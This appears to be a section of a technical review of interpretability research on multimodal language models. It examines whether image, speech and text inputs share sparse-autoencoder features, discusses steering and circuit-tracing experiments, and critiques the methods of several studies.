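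The adapter's output enters the model where words do, but the adapter evidently doesn't translate pictures into words there. The layers between the input and the point where image and text features match do part of the conversion, although they were trained only on text. A better adapter might move that point to an earlier layer. This model scored 40% on GQA, a test of questions about images, compared with 62% for LLaVA 1.5 7B, whose training also adjusted the language model.

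Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, found the late match again in two sizes of Gemma 2 but not in Llama 3.1 8B, where the text SAEs reconstructed image vectors poorly at every layer. Llama may represent images along directions that its text features do not cover. The SAEs could also be the problem, since a public set for Llama 3.1 8B separated languages poorly in earlier steering experiments by Al Ghussin and colleagues.

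Kravets and colleagues then trained the adapter with an extra objective that penalizes image vectors the text SAEs cannot reconstruct. This made the image vectors match from the first layer in all three models. To find out whether the language model uses text features at image positions, they edited 100 photographs inside Gemma 2 2B. At the patches showing an object, they subtracted the direction of its text feature, or added the direction for a different object. These are the results with DINOv2, an image encoder that learned without captions, as judged by another language model:

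| Adapter training | Edit | Clean success | Success with invented details | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Remove object | 10 | 2 | 88 |
| Ordinary | Replace object | 3 | 0 | 97 |
| With the SAE objective | Remove object | 47 | 49 | 4 |
| With the SAE objective | Replace object | 59 | 28 | 13 |

In one example, adding "dog" made the model describe a cat on a couch as a dog on a couch. Subtracting "cat" made it describe a person there instead.

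The language model can therefore use text features at image positions, but ordinary training does not produce image vectors that researchers can edit this way. The successes don't show that images and text share features naturally, because the extra training objective required them to.

The choice of encoder also affects this test. With CLIP, most edits failed even after the extra training. The patch that most strongly activated an object's feature was on the object in only 20% of cases in CLIP, compared with 93% in DINOv2. An edit can therefore fail because the information is at a different patch, even if the feature is right.

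### When the model reads the image

Vectors at image positions may come to resemble text only after the rest of the model has stopped using them. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) found signs of this in LLaVA-Next 7B, whose language model was further trained on images. They trained SAEs on images and text at five layers, from layer 8 to layer 24 of 32. In a sample of features that people inspected, the share that responded to the same thing in images and text rose with depth.

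The researchers also set all the image vectors to zero at one layer at a time. In early layers this ruined the model's descriptions, but after layer 12 (38% of the depth) it barely affected their coherence. Alone, this is weak evidence that later layers depend less on the image vectors, because a model that has lost the image could still write a coherent but wrong description. Steering the image vectors also had less effect in later layers, which supports this conclusion.

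In the steering test, Rajaram and colleagues tried to make the model describe one kind of object as another. Vectors computed from photographs worked. For example, steering a picture of hay bales towards "pizza" produced a description of a picnic that was still outdoors. Vectors computed from the objects' names did no better than random ones. This result is consistent with the failed edits under ordinary adapter training, although the two models learned from images in different ways.

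*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports a more favourable result. It compares the most active 1% of SAE features for images and text about the same class of object in LLaVA 1.5, and the two sets overlapped for most of the classes examined. The paper presents this as exploratory, and some of the overlap could come from features that respond to almost any input. Comparing images of one class with text about another would show how much of the overlap comes from such features.

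### A circuit for Mars

*Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) investigates how Gemma 3 4B gets from an image to a word. The researchers trained a separate transcoder for each of the model's 34 MLP blocks, each with about 164,000 features, of which 48 are active at a time. The training data combined plain text, captioned photographs and questions about images. Gemma 3's image positions can attend to one another in both directions, so every patch can draw on the whole picture, whereas the order of the shapes mattered when Claude read SVG code. The researchers adapted the attribution graphs to allow for this two-way attention.

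Features that combine a visual and a verbal concept appeared only from around layer 20 (59% of the way through the model). Earlier features mostly responded to one kind of input. Simple content may be an exception, since features for numerals were already active in lower layers for an image of an incomplete sum.

One graph shows how the model completes "This is the planet" when given a picture of Mars. General visual features for planets activate more specific ones, which lead to a feature for both the appearance of Mars and its name. That feature contributes most to the output. The planet features also activate features for rockets and space shuttles, although the picture contains neither. Yang and colleagues regard this as a purely visual association, but the model could equally have learned it from text about space.

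To test the circuit, Yang and colleagues suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers and activated those they had found with a picture of Earth. The later features and the output both changed to Earth. This resembles the swap of "small" for "hot" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the evidence is weaker. They report only one example, without a success rate or the strength of the change, and they ran it on a version of the model in which transcoders replace the MLP blocks.

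The Mars swap shows only that one visual concept can replace another, because both sets of features came from pictures. To show that pictures and words are interchangeable, the researchers would have to take the Earth features from a sentence and insert them while the model processes a picture of Mars.

The transcoders could also overstate how much image and text features overlap. They were trained on captioned photographs, whereas the dictionary behind Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature was trained only on text. Training on the pairs could have created a link between images and text that the model itself lacks.

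Another feature responded to examples of sea urchins, sea slugs and sea cucumbers. These animals look quite different, so the likely link is their English names, as it was for the "cloud computing" feature that fired on pictures of clouds. But the examples included captions, so the feature may just be responding to the word "sea" in them.

### Different components for the same task

A feature describes what the model represents, while the attention heads and neurons do the computing. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) compared the attention heads and neurons in three models, Qwen2-VL 7B, Pixtral 12B and Gemma 3 12B. They wrote an image version and a text version of five tasks. In the counting task, for example, the model counts the bananas in a picture or in a list of words. The other tasks involve arithmetic, the positions of coloured objects, facts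 about people and landmarks, and the mood of a scene.

For each version, they estimated every component's influence with a form of attribution patching and kept the smallest set that reproduced at least 80% of the model's performance. On average, this took 7% of the components for text and 15% for images. They then compared the two sets with an overlap score, rescaled so that random sets of the same sizes would score 0, much as Gröger and colleagues rescale similarity scores. The average across tasks and models was 18%. Nikankin and colleagues also divided each circuit by position and exchanged one part at a time between the image and text versions:

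| Positions | Overlap | Performance after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| The data (picture or equivalent text) | close to zero | no better than with random components |
| The question | 12% | largely preserved |
| The last token | 38% | largely preserved |

The researchers exchanged lists of components, not activations. For the question, they kept the components that had mattered for images and tested whether those components could also support the text version. They could, which suggests that different components can do the same job, but does not show that feature values from an image would work in a text run.

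Text and image circuits can share features even when they have few components in common. For example, two attention heads can write the same "banana" feature to the residual stream, one in response to a word and the other in response to an image patch. A text dictionary would then find one shared feature, even though the circuits share no components.

### How late alignment can lower accuracy

The three models generally answered the text versions more accurately than the image versions, and Nikankin and colleagues attribute part of the gap to how late in the layers image vectors come to resemble text vectors. They compared each image vector with the most similar vector from the equivalent text. The similarity rose slowly and became high only in later layers. Wu and colleagues had found that images lie close to matching captions, and this result adds how that closeness changes across layers.

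The delay matters because attention gives each position access only to what other positions contain at the same layer. Suppose the model copies information from the image patches to the word "bananas" in the question at layers 8 to 14, but the patches don't represent bananas in a text-like form until layer 22. The copied information then comes from the less suitable earlier vectors, because later layers can't send the improved version back.

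Nikankin and colleagues ran a model once, recorded the image vectors from a later layer, and put them into an earlier layer in a second run. This back-patching raised accuracy on images by 4.6 percentage points on average and closed about 32% of the gap between image and text accuracy. The gains ranged from 0.3 points for Qwen on facts to 17.8 for Pixtral on the mood of a scene. Without that largest gain, a simple average over the other 14 combinations of model and task would be about 3.7 points.

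A second run also gives the image more computation, which might improve accuracy regardless of the vectors' form. As a control, the researchers back-patched the text versions, which improved less than the image versions in about 79% of cases. This supports their explanation, but the text versions started from higher accuracy and had less room to improve. The researchers also tried many pairs of layers and used the best one for each task. Choosing the pair on one set of questions and measuring the gain on another would keep a lucky choice from inflating the result.

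Qwen2-VL's language model began as a text model, while Gemma 3's learned from images during its original training. Both ended up with largely separate circuits, so adding an encoder to a finished text model can't be the only cause of the separation.

Late alignment also does not explain every error on images. When shown a hand with six fingers, Gemma answered "five", and in Yang and colleagues' graph of this case, a visual feature for a hand connected directly to features for the number five. They found features that respond to groups of three objects in other images, but none for six in this one. The encoder may never have supplied the count, in which case translating the image into text features sooner would not help.

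### Combining several visual features

In *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou (2026) disputes the assumption that features useful for a task can be combined freely, but does not test the related question of whether images and words share features. The experiments use Qwen3-VL 8B and simple scenes of coloured shapes, with seven types of question. Zhou trained an SAE at layer 21 of 36 (58% of the depth) because a classifier could identify the type of question there with 99% accuracy. However, the classifier used an average over the whole input, so it may have learned the type from the wording ("How many ...") rather than from anything visual.

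One set of features was selective for a type of question, and another distinguished reasoning from describing an image. Setting the first set to zero at the image positions changed 57% of the answers, so they depend heavily on those positions at this layer. If this also holds for Qwen's other tasks, Qwen differs from LLaVA-Next, where the image vectors seemed to matter little after the first 38% of the layers.

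Strengthening the first set raised accuracy by 0.37 points on the test questions, while changing both sets lowered it by 1.71. Zhou concludes that the sets interfere with each other. But control experiments with shuffled sets also lowered accuracy, by about 0.7 points, with a standard deviation of 0.5 to 1.0. The contrast was larger on NLVR2, a test with photographs, where strengthening the first set raised accuracy by 2.5 points and changing both lowered it by 6.3.

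The formula in the paper raises a further problem. It changes a vector $x$ to

$$x' = x + \sum_j (\lambda - 1)\, f_j(x)\, d_j ,$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the intervention. Zhou used $\lambda = 2$ for the first set and $\lambda = 0.5$ for both together, to make the two changes equally large. By this formula, the first doubles the features and the second halves them. The loss of accuracy could then come from weakening useful features, not from combining them. The experiments may not follow the formula exactly, since $\lambda = 1$ should change nothing but lowered accuracy by 16 points at layer 10. Until this is clear, the result is a reason to test combinations of concepts, not good evidence that they fail.

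### Speech

Few dictionary studies so far have examined language models that process both speech and text. Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026) describe *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* as the first such study, to their knowledge, of the language model inside a text-to-speech system. The system, CosyVoice3, reads text and generates 25 speech tokens per second, which other networks turn into sound. Its language model has 24 layers and only half a billion parameters.

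The researchers called an SAE feature mixed if speech tokens made up more than 20% but less than 80% of the 20 positions where it activated most strongly. The share of mixed features peaked at 47.3% at layer 12, halfway through the model, and fell to 4.1% at layer 20 (83% of the depth), where 74.3% of features responded mainly to speech. This rise and fall resembles the pattern for languages, in which the middle layers share features and later layers prepare a particular output.

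However, a mixed feature does not necessarily represent the same thing in both inputs. The model can do little to connect text with sound by layer 0, yet 42.6% of the features there were already mixed. Features that fire on almost any input would also count as mixed, as they did in the early checkpoints of the Japanese and English model.

Gemini wrote a description of each feature, then used it to try to recognize further examples. The researchers measured its success with AUROC, the probability of rating a true example above a false one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. At layer 20, the average was 0.92 for text features, 0.65 for speech features and 0.56 for mixed features. Most mixed features therefore had no description that worked well for both speech and text, although some did, such as one that responded to the sound "ohl" whether spoken or written.

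That example also shows why a text-to-speech system is a limited test. It has to connect spelling with pronunciation, but it could do this without connecting the spoken word "bridge" to the concept of a bridge. A model that answers questions about recordings would have to connect the spoken word to the concept.

Steering individual features changed the voice. Strengthening one raised the estimated probability of laughter from 0.02 to 0.79, and steering another changed the length of the speech from 4.0 seconds to between 2.8 and 10.6 seconds while preserving the words. But Koriagin and colleagues changed these features only at speech positions. They did not test whether a feature taken from the text had the same effect on the speech.

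### One store of concepts or separate routes

Experiments at the image positions in Gemma and LLaVA-Next suggest that images and text take separate routes that meet in the second half of the model. The results mostly contradict the idea of one store of concepts for every kind of input, which predicts that text features respond to pictures early and that editing a picture with them works without special training. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is active on photographs halfway through the model, which suggests that the routes can also meet somewhat earlier.

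Some separation between image and text features is useful because a model has to preserve visual details that few sentences mention, such as the exact edge of an object. It would lose them if it immediately converted every image patch into verbal concepts. Yang and colleagues found that Gemma's high-level features still grouped sea otters with seals and beavers, which look alike, even where their meanings differ. Image and text processing may therefore never merge completely, even in layers with many shared features.

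But most of these measurements come from the image positions, and the model produces its answer at the text positions. Attention could carry image information to the question's tokens in the first half of the model, and that information could be turned into shared concepts there long before the image patches themselves resemble text. The exchanges by Nikankin and colleagues fit this account, since the parts of the circuit for the question and the answer worked for both images and text.

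Dictionary studies have not tested this directly. Venhoff and colleagues excluded text positions from their label test because the words of the question would themselves have produced matches. A neutral question such as "What is this?" would avoid the problem. Researchers could ask it about a photograph of a bridge and a written description of one, compare the text features at the last token, and then swap those features' values between the two runs.
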